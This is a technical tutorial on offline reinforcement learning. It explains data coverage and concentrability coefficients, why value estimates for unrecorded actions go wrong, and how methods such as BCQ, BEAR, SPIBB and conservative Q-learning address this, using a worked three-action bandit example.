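# Conservative Q-learning and data coverage in offline reinforcement learning

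## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its task is to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In most methods, the agent learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded decisions made by some other policy, without trying anything in the environment. Older papers call this problem "batch reinforcement learning".

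Learning from a fixed dataset is useful in fields such as medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but the treatment histories of real patients could serve as data. Training in simulation is often not an option either. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that accurate simulators are hard to obtain when patients, students or customers are part of the environment.

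A record shows only what followed the action someone took. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this limitation with a method called CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions the data do not support. How much anyone can prove about a policy learned this way depends on which decisions the records contain.

### States, actions and values

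The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$ (a patient's condition, say), actions $a$ (the available treatments), a reward $r(s,a)$, probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return is

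$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. Some papers drop the discount and instead fix a number of steps $H$, which plays the same role as the effective horizon.

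The Q-function is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Averaging it over the policy's own actions gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. The Bellman equation ties each value to the values one step later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}V^\pi(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

In words, the value of a decision is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies a version in which the best next action replaces the policy's own:

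$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Q-value iteration starts from any guess at $Q$, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, and uses the result as the next guess. The guesses converge on the true values because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Q-learning methods approximate this procedure from samples. However, the convergence argument assumes an update at every state-action pair, and a fixed dataset supplies updates only at the pairs it contains.

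Occupancy is the last basic quantity. It measures how often a policy visits each pair, with early visits weighing more:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a;\pi).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values $d^\pi(s,a)$ sum to one, so $d^\pi$ is a probability distribution. We can also write the return as $J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so it depends on the policy only through how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted.

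### What the records leave out

The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever produced the dataset, such as a physician, an old controller, or a mixture of several. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Theorists usually simplify by treating the records as independent draws from a data distribution $\mu(s,a)$, although consecutive steps of one treatment history depend on one another. An action that never or almost never appears in the dataset for a given state is unsupported in that state, or "out-of-distribution" in the literature.

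Suppose a dataset contains 100 records from a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state, here with three actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chose A 80 times, with a mean reward of 0.5, and B 20 times, with a mean reward of 0.6. It never chose C. Because there is only one state and no future to plan for, the Q-value of an action is its mean reward. B looks better than A, but the evidence is weak. If each reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, A succeeded 40 times in 80 and B 12 times in 20, and the gap of 0.1 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.12. The dataset contains no evidence about C.

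More records from the same behaviour policy would separate A from B but give no information about C. Suppose the true means of A and B equal the recorded ones, and C's reward is either always 0 or always 1. The records are the same in both cases, so any learner chooses C with the same probability $p$. If it otherwise chooses B, its average loss is $0.6p$ when C's reward is 0 and $0.4(1-p)$ when C's reward is 1. The larger of these losses is smallest at $p=0.4$, where both equal 0.24, however many records the behaviour policy generates.

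An online learner would take action C a few times. Kumar and colleagues say this kind of trial is why ordinary reinforcement learning recovers from its own errors. When an estimate is too high, the agent tries the action, and the lower-than-expected reward corrects the estimate. Offline, the dataset has no record that could correct an inflated value for C, and a policy that maximises estimated value will select an action whose value is overestimated in this way.

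In problems with many states, overestimates can spread from one state to another. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including actions the dataset doesn't contain for that state. If that maximum is an overestimate, it raises the target for the preceding state, and then for the state before that. During training, this problem arises only with unrecorded actions, because every next state in an update comes from the dataset. The learned policy may well reach unrecorded states when it runs, however.

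Levine and colleagues described offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To beat the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently, and the data are then an imperfect guide. Levine and colleagues saw no remedy if rewarding regions were missing from the data, so they assumed that the dataset covers these regions adequately. They noted in a footnote that stating this condition formally was an open problem.

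### Measuring coverage

Much of the theory now states the condition as a ratio. In the definition that Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use, the concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

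Zero divided by zero counts as zero, and anything positive divided by zero as infinity. $C^*$ is the coefficient of the optimal policy.

The ratio matters because it converts errors on the data into errors on the policy. A learner can keep its average error small over the recorded pairs, but the return of $\pi$ depends on the errors at the pairs that $\pi$ visits. Since $d^\pi(s,a)\le C^\pi\mu(s,a)$ everywhere, any non-negative error $\xi$ satisfies

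$$\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\xi(s,a)\;\le\;C^\pi\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\xi(s,a).$$

An average error of 0.01 on the data can thus grow to at most 0.05 for a policy whose coefficient is 5.

With one state, a policy's occupancy is its action probabilities, and $C^*$ is the reciprocal of the fraction of records that contain the best action.

| Best action | Share of the records | $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.25 |
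| B | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | infinite |

All three rows use the same records, but the coefficient changes because it depends on which action is best, which nobody knows beforehand. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes more generally that $C^*$ cannot be computed exactly from the data, because its definition includes the unknown optimal policy. The shares are also only estimates of how often the behaviour policy takes each action. An action that the policy takes one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 records. The true coefficient of C might therefore be 100 rather than infinity, though with only 100 records that is hardly better.

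The coefficient is at least 1 because both distributions sum to one, and it equals 1 only when the data distribution matches the policy's occupancy exactly. If $C^*=5$, at least a fifth of the data distribution looks as if the optimal policy had produced it, and the rest can be anything.

These definitions give four kinds of coverage. Full coverage means that every state-action pair has probability at least $\mu_{\min}>0$ in the data. All-policy coverage means that $C^\pi$ stays below one common bound for every policy, so the data contain everything any policy could reach. Single-policy coverage requires a finite $C^\pi$ only for the comparator, the policy that the guarantee compares the learned policy to. Expert-only coverage means that $C^*$ is 1 or close to 1, so almost all the data come from a good policy.

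Full coverage implies the other bounds. An occupancy is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so $C^\pi\le 1/\mu_{\min}$ for every policy, including the optimal one. A bound for a single policy does not imply full coverage. In the 100 records, the policy "always take B" has a coefficient of 5, yet C is missing. All-policy coverage does not imply full coverage either, because the data may lack states that no policy can reach.

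Even with full coverage, the bound $1/\mu_{\min}$ is at least the number of pairs, because the probabilities sum to one and $\mu_{\min}$ is therefore at most one over that number. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives Go as a case where all-policy coverage is hardly better, since almost every pair can be reached by some policy. Uniform coverage is not always preferable, even where it is feasible. If the behaviour policy had chosen A, B and C equally often, $C^*$ would be 3 whichever action was best. The lopsided records give a smaller $C^*$ if A is best and a larger one otherwise.

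The coefficient is a worst case over state-action pairs, so a policy can have a large coefficient because of an action it rarely takes. A policy that takes B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time earns almost the same as one that always takes B, but its coefficient is infinite because the data never contain C. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026) still assumes single-policy coverage, but its comparator is the best policy under a penalty for straying from a given reference policy. This comparator gives some probability to every action the reference policy uses, so the data must contain all of those actions, good or bad, at the states the comparator visits.

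### Four things a guarantee can mean

The guarantees in papers on offline learning differ considerably in strength. The weakest is that the estimated value of a policy does not exceed its true value, $\hat V^\pi(s)\le V^\pi(s)$. The first result Kumar and colleagues prove for CQL is a bound of this kind, assuming that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability at each recorded state. The bound is useful because whoever deploys the policy can expect at least the estimated return. But when rewards cannot be negative, an estimate of zero everywhere also satisfies it, so the bound alone does not show whether the policy is good.

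Safe improvement requires that, with high probability, $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_\beta)-\zeta$ for some small $\zeta$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues prove a result of this form too. If the recorded means are the true ones, the behaviour policy in the example earns $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.6=0.52$ per decision, so always taking A, which earns 0.5, meets the requirement with $\zeta=0.02$. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, also meets it if the imitation is accurate. The guarantee is more useful when experienced physicians made the recorded decisions than when the actions were chosen at random.

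A comparator guarantee is stronger because it bounds the suboptimality $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$ against every covered policy $\pi$ at once, with an error that grows with $C^\pi$ and shrinks with more records. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed in 2021 that lower-confidence-bound learning, which ranks choices by a cautious estimate of their value, has this type of guarantee. Safe improvement follows from it because the behaviour policy always covers itself with a coefficient of 1. In the example, the learned policy has to come close to both A and B, but the gap can be larger for B, which has only 20 records.

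Che explains that when the data need to cover only a single policy, the learner aims to match that policy rather than approximate the optimal one. The covered policy need not be one that anybody followed, so matching it can still improve on the recorded behavior. Suppose a task has two steps, the second step starts from the same state whatever happened in the first, and each right action earns a reward of 1. Half the records come from a policy that takes the right action only at the first step, and the other half from a policy that takes it only at the second. No recorded sequence contains both right actions, but each appears in half of the records for its step. The policy that takes both therefore has a coefficient of 2, and a comparator guarantee applies to it.

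Most readers will take "guarantee" to mean near-optimality, that is, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon$, either on average over datasets or with probability at least $1-\delta$. A comparator guarantee delivers this whenever $C^*$ is finite and the dataset is large enough. When $C^*$ is infinite, the calculation with the two worlds rules out near-optimality, but a learner can sometimes still guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can. In the example, let C be the best action, so that $C^*$ is infinite, and let the records of A and B grow without limit. A learner can then establish that B's expected reward is 0.6, choose B, and beat the behaviour policy's 0.52. It cannot find out how much better C would have been.

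## Before 2020: guarantees that needed data on everything

Researchers proved guarantees for learning from fixed datasets well before the name "offline reinforcement learning" became common. Much of that work was on fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-value iteration for problems with too many states to store a value for each one. It searches a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, such as all the functions one neural network can represent with different weights, and runs as follows.

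1. Start from any function $f_0$ in $\mathcal F$.
2. In round $k$, compute a target $y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')$ for each record $(s,a,r,s')$.
3. Let $f_k$ be the function in $\mathcal F$ that predicts these targets from the pairs $(s,a)$ with the smallest average squared error.
4. After enough rounds, output the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

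The regression in step 3 approximates a Bellman update. With unlimited records, the best prediction of $y$ at a pair $(s,a)$ is the average of $y$ at that pair, $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')]$. This function is written $\mathcal Tf_{k-1}$. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), run on recorded data with slowly changing targets, approximates the same procedure.

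The maximum in step 2 ranges over every action, but the regression in step 3 fits $f_k$ only at recorded pairs. Suppose a network trained on the 100 bandit records outputs 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for the unrecorded C. The outputs for A and B match the recorded means, but the output for C comes from how the network happens to generalise, since it does not affect the squared error. The greedy policy chooses C. If C's reward is always 0, the policy earns nothing, whereas B would have earned 0.6.

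### The guarantee under all-policy coverage

Two assumptions exclude this outcome. Under all-policy coverage, the data contain C if any candidate policy takes it. Bellman completeness requires $\mathcal Tf$ to lie in $\mathcal F$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, so that the right answer to each round's regression is always available. (Without completeness, this kind of iteration can diverge even if $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function.)

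Jiang and Xie give the resulting bound for a learner that estimates the return of every policy in a class $\Pi$ and picks the policy with the highest estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any comparator $\pi$ in $\Pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\big(\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}C^{\pi'}\big)\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The bound depends on the numbers of functions and policies only through a logarithm, so the classes can be very large. Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound, or keeps it fixed if the coefficient also quadruples. The worst-covered policy in $\Pi$ determines the coefficient, even if the comparator is well covered.

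Nobody can try every policy in a large class, which is why fitted Q-iteration matters in practice. Chen and Jiang proved a similar bound for it, with one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their coefficient $C$ is also somewhat stricter, since it limits the ratio to $\mu$ for whatever any policy could visit at any single step, including policies that change over time. The required number of records is then of order

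$$n\approx\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

for a loss of at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. With $C=5$, $\gamma=0.9$, a logarithm of 20 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 100 million records before the constant. The formula is useful for how the need for data scales. It is a poor guide to how much data a particular problem needs.

The coefficient goes back to work by Rémi Munos in 2003. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) bounded the loss of a related method in terms of concentrability and how far the function class falls short of completeness, but it assumed a simulator that could generate samples. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) used one recorded trajectory of another policy and required that trajectory to be "sufficiently rich", which is the coverage assumption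 again. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) did the same for a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In both 2008 papers, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records. Chen and Jiang's square-root rate is better, though they assume a finite function class and the older results allow infinite ones.

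Whether any dataset can satisfy the assumption depends on the environment. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own leaf. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. With two actions and twenty steps, the learner has to find that leaf among 1,048,576. No data distribution keeps $C$ small here, and even a learner that can explore needs a number of samples proportional to the number of leaves. By contrast, some environments have rich observations, such as camera images, that come from a small number of hidden states. In these environments, there is a data distribution for which $C$ is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many different images there are. This result only shows that such a distribution exists, and a real dataset, such as a hospital's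 records, might not follow it.

### How one error spreads

The proof for fitted Q-iteration shows where the demand for so much data comes from. Let $\|g\|_\nu$ be the root-mean-square size of $g$ over pairs drawn from a distribution $\nu$. Completeness and enough records make the regression error $\|f_k-\mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\mu$ small on the data. For a policy that visits pairs with distribution $\nu$, coverage limits the growth of this error to a factor of $\sqrt C$, the square root because the coefficient applies to the squared error. But $f_k$ also inherits the errors of $f_{k-1}$ through the maximum in its targets:

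$$\|f_k-Q^*\|_\nu\;\le\;\sqrt C\,\|f_k-\mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\mu+\gamma\,\|f_{k-1}-Q^*\|_{\nu'}.$$

The distribution $\nu'$ describes the next step if the next action is the one with the largest value under either $f_{k-1}$ or $Q^*$. An action can have the largest value because it is good or because $f_{k-1}$ overestimates it, and nobody can know beforehand which actions will be overestimated. So the data have to cover $\nu'$ too, and the distribution after it, whichever actions are overestimated.

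Applying the inequality once per round gives a total error of at most $\sqrt C\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)+\gamma^kV_{\max}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest regression error in any round. At each state it visits, the greedy policy can lose at most the error at the best action plus the error at the action it takes, and summing these losses over time multiplies the bound by $2/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=5$, a regression error of 0.01 gives a bound on the lost return of about 4.5 after many rounds, when the return itself cannot exceed 10.

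When $C$ is infinite there is no bound, and the bandit shows how the values can go wrong. Suppose the same decision now repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, and C's reward is always 0. The best policy always takes B and has a value of $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. If the network's output for C stays 0.3 above its output for B, as in the first round, fitted Q-iteration settles at 8.6 for A, 8.7 for B and 9.0 for C. The values of A and B are far too high, although both actions have plenty of records, because every target includes the value of C. The function still satisfies the Bellman optimality equation exactly at A and B, the only actions where the data can be used to check it, so a small regression error does not show that the values are right.

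The result is worse if the output for C is always 1.5 times the output for B. Each round then multiplies the previous value of B by $0.9\times1.5=1.35$ and adds 0.6. Starting from zero, the estimate in the seventh round passes 10, the largest return any policy could have, and it keeps growing.

An inequality from Jiang and Xie separates the places where errors do harm. For any function $f$ with greedy policy $\pi_f$,

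$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal Tf]\Big).$$

The first average is over pairs the optimal policy visits, and it is large when $f$ is too low there. The second is over pairs the learned policy visits, and it is large when $f$ is too high there. In the version that settles at 9.0, the first average is zero and the second is $9.0-0.9\times9.0=0.9$, all of it from C, so the bound is 9. The actual loss is 6. Requiring data on the pairs the optimal policy visits is reasonable. The learned policy is harder to handle because it depends on the data and on the errors, so the older proofs required coverage of every policy that might be learned.

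### The same failure in deep networks

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and tested how much it matters. Their main example was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its actions are continuous, so a dataset can never contain more than a few of the possible actions for a state. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, and gave it three datasets without letting it act:

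- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent:** the experience of another DDPG agent while that agent was still learning, so that both trained on the same records at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from a fully trained agent.

Each experiment used five random seeds. In all three, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because a large gap appeared in every trial even though the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset. Only the agent that chose the actions kept receiving data about its own mistakes. On the expert's data, the agent that could not act soon moved to actions the expert never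 took, and its estimates for them diverged.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern when they trained another algorithm, soft actor-critic, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative, but the estimated values were large and positive. Adding more expert data did not help, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

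Both groups also found cases where an unmodified algorithm did well, consistent with the theory. Fujimoto and colleagues collected 5,000 steps with a random policy on each of two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, and DDPG learned both. In the experiments from the 2019 paper that introduced BEAR, a standard method often did well on data from a random policy, which covers the whole action space, but failed on data from a near-optimal one. A learner that takes a maximum over actions needs data that includes mistakes, and a better behaviour policy makes fewer of them.

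The problem extended beyond robots with continuous actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing methods on several Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy for each game. Those methods did worse than both an online DQN and the policy that produced the data.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to keep unsupported actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues first did this in tabular Q-learning, by taking the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. They proved that if the environment is deterministic, and every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. The theorem requires no other coverage.

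On the 100 bandit records, the rule excludes C and chooses B. But it counts an action as recorded after a single appearance, so if the behaviour policy had tried C once and received a lucky reward of 1, the rule would allow C, estimate its value at 1 and choose it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where one record of a transition is enough to determine its reward and next state.

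With continuous actions, a recorded state almost never occurs twice, so the deep version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), replaces the lookup with a generative network that learns to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. BCQ draws ten of these actions, lets a second network adjust each within a fixed range, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method reduces to behaviour cloning with one draw and no adjustment, and to Q-learning with unlimited draws and adjustments. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on all three datasets and on a fourth, which held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. Behaviour cloning did better on pure expert data. When Fujimoto and colleagues widened the adjustment range on that data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. A version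 of BCQ for discrete actions did best in the Atari comparison.

The BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) paper argued that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy acts nearly at random, a policy that has to resemble it will too, even when the data are good enough to learn a much better one. BEAR instead lets the policy choose any probabilities for its actions, as long as the behaviour policy takes each of those actions with at least some threshold probability.

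They also bounded the cost of the restriction. If the learner may only use policies from a set $\Pi$, its final gap to the optimal value is, up to a constant, at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\delta]\Big]+\frac{b(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the error of the Bellman updates, $C(\Pi)$ compares the states that policies in $\Pi$ can reach with the states in the data, and $b(\Pi)$ is the most a single update can lose because the best action is not allowed. A larger $\Pi$ raises the first term and lowers the second. In the one-step bandit, a set that contains only the behaviour policy gives 0.52. Allowing A and B gives 0.6, which is the best possible if C's reward is always 0, but 0.4 below the best if it is always 1. Allowing C as well brings back the network's 0.9.

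The data therefore has to cover only the allowed policies instead of every policy, though it is less clear how much this helps. The bound that Kumar and colleagues give for $C(\Pi)$ grows with the inverse of the smallest probability, in the data, of any state an allowed policy can reach. With 10,000 reachable states, that probability is at most one in 10,000, and with $\gamma=0.9$ and a threshold of 0.05 the coefficient can be more than 85,000 times that of the behaviour policy. The experiments support the method better than the bound does. On four simulated robots, with a million transitions per dataset and five seeds, BEAR was the only method that learned from both random and near-optimal data. On data from a half-trained policy, it beat BCQ by a large margin, and BCQ often did about as well as behaviour cloning. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs.

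Two other methods from 2019 impose the restriction differently. BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic), by Yifan Wu, George Tucker and Ofir Nachum, subtracts a penalty that grows as the learned policy moves away from an estimate of the behaviour policy. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), by Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes, keeps the behaviour policy's probability for any pair with fewer records than a chosen threshold and can redistribute only the remaining probability. With a threshold of 10 in the bandit, SPIBB moves all the probability to B. With a threshold of 30, B's 20 records are too few, so the policy stays at 80% A and 20% B. One lucky record of C would do no harm under either threshold.

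All of these methods depend on knowing the behaviour policy, which is usually not recorded. BCQ trains its generative network to estimate it. BEAR fits a policy to the data and measures the distance to it, and BRAC needs a similar estimate for its penalty. SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities for exactly the state-action pairs with few records. If the estimate is wrong, the restriction favours the wrong actions. In some HalfCheetah runs with slightly different settings, Fujimoto and colleagues saw BCQ's values become unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. They suspected that the generative network had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data.

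The behaviour policy is harder to estimate from mixed data. Suppose half the physicians in a dataset prescribe 2 mg of a drug and the other half prescribe 8 mg to the same kind of patient. BEAR fits a single bell curve, which would peak at 5 mg, a dose nobody gave. A policy that stays close to the curve can prescribe that dose, even though the data don't show what happens to patients who take it. CQL, which three of BEAR's four authors published with Aurick Zhou in 2020, does not need a model of the behaviour policy, because it lowers the value estimates themselves.

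## 2020: conservative Q-learning and the coverage it assumes

Kumar and colleagues build CQL by adding two terms to the usual regression, and they put no explicit restriction on the learned policy.

### Building the objective

Let $\hat Q^k$ be the estimate after $k$ rounds, and let $\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k(s,a)$ be the target computed from the records: the recorded reward plus the discounted estimated value, under the policy $\pi$, of the recorded next state. Ordinary training picks the next estimate by minimising the Bellman error

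$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset. As in fitted Q-iteration, this leaves the values of unrecorded actions unconstrained.

The first added term is the mean value of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$ at states from the dataset, multiplied by a conservatism weight $\alpha$. Minimising the sum lowers the values of the actions that $\mu(a\mid s)$ makes likely, whether or not the dataset contains them. The learner chooses $\mu(a\mid s)$, which is not the data distribution $\mu(s,a)$ used to measure coverage.

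On its own, this term also lowers the values of well-supported actions. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the mean value of the actions in the data:

$$\hat Q^{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q-\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records at state $s$ that contain action $a$. CQL doesn't have to model this distribution, because averaging $Q$ over the recorded actions gives the second mean. It therefore avoids BEAR's problem in the example of physicians who prescribe 2 mg or 8 mg, where BEAR's fitted curve peaks at a dose nobody gave.

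It remains to choose $\mu(a\mid s)$. To evaluate one fixed policy, the right choice is that policy, $\mu=\pi$. During learning the policy keeps changing, and a full evaluation of every intermediate policy would be slow. Kumar and colleagues instead take the $\mu$ that makes the penalty largest, which is the one that favours the actions with the highest current estimates, and add its entropy $\mathcal H(\mu)$ so that it stays spread over several actions. The maximum of $\mathbb E_\mu[Q]+\mathcal H(\mu)$ has a closed form. The best $\mu(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the maximum is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. The result is the variant called CQL($\mathcal H$):

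$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q-\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k\big)^2\Big].$$

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. Suppose the network in the bandit again outputs 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C. Normalizing the exponentials of these values gives $\mu=(0.28,\,0.31,\,0.41)$, while the data shares are $(0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$. The slope of the penalty with respect to each action's value is $\alpha$ times $\mu$ minus the data share, so a gradient step lowers C the most, lowers B a little and raises A.

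*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021) gives another interpretation of the same penalty. Up to a constant, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of recorded actions and the policy proportional to $e^Q$. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. In the example, the penalty before weighting is 1.26, the sum of the divergence, 0.76, and the entropy of the recorded actions, 0.50, which does not depend on $Q$. Minimising the penalty makes the policy implied by the values more like the data, even though nothing constrains the policy directly.

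Kumar and colleagues describe two more variants. CQL($\rho$) replaces the entropy with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference distribution $\rho$, usually the previous policy, and trains more stably when actions have many dimensions. CQL(var) comes from robust optimisation and penalises the variance of the Q-values across actions. All three variants can be added to Q-learning, which uses a maximum in the target, or to a method that trains a separate policy.

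### What one update does

The effect is easiest to see when the learner stores one number per state-action pair. At a pair with records, the derivative of the objective is zero when

$$\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)+\alpha\big(\mu(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)=0,$$

and dividing by $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ gives the update

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q^k(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

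An action that $\mu$ takes more often than the data loses value, and one that $\mu$ takes less often gains value.

In this example, $\alpha=0.1$ and the evaluated policy chooses A and B half the time each, so $\pi=\mu=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. Because the bandit has one step, the targets are the recorded means.

| Action | Recorded mean | Data share | $\mu/\hat\pi_\beta-1$ | CQL's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
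| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.375 | 0.5375 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The policy's estimated value is $0.5\times0.5375+0.5\times0.45=0.494$, below the 0.55 given by the recorded means, even though the estimate for A is too high. Without the subtracted term, the update is the target minus $\alpha\mu/\hat\pi_\beta$. The estimates for the two actions are then 0.4375 and 0.35, both below the recorded means, and the policy's value is 0.394. Including the subtracted term therefore raises the policy's value by exactly $\alpha$ per decision.

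### Where the coverage assumption enters

The update divides by $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, so Kumar and colleagues assume $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>0$ for every action at every state in the dataset. Their first theorem also requires that $\mu(a\mid s)$ take only actions with $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)>0$. Because $\hat\pi_\beta$ is computed from counts in the dataset, each recorded state must have at least one record of every action, even if the behaviour policy would eventually have tried them all.

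Suppose $\mu$ gives C a probability of 0.1 in the bandit, and $\alpha=0.1$. No record contains C, so $Q(C)$ appears in the objective only through the term $0.1\times0.1\times Q(C)$. This term lowers the objective by 10 at $Q(C)=-1000$ and by 100 at $Q(C)=-10{,}000$. It can fall without limit, so the tabular objective has no minimum. In the log-sum-exp version, the slope shrinks toward zero as $Q(C)$ falls and the objective stays bounded below, but no finite value of $Q(C)$ attains the bound.

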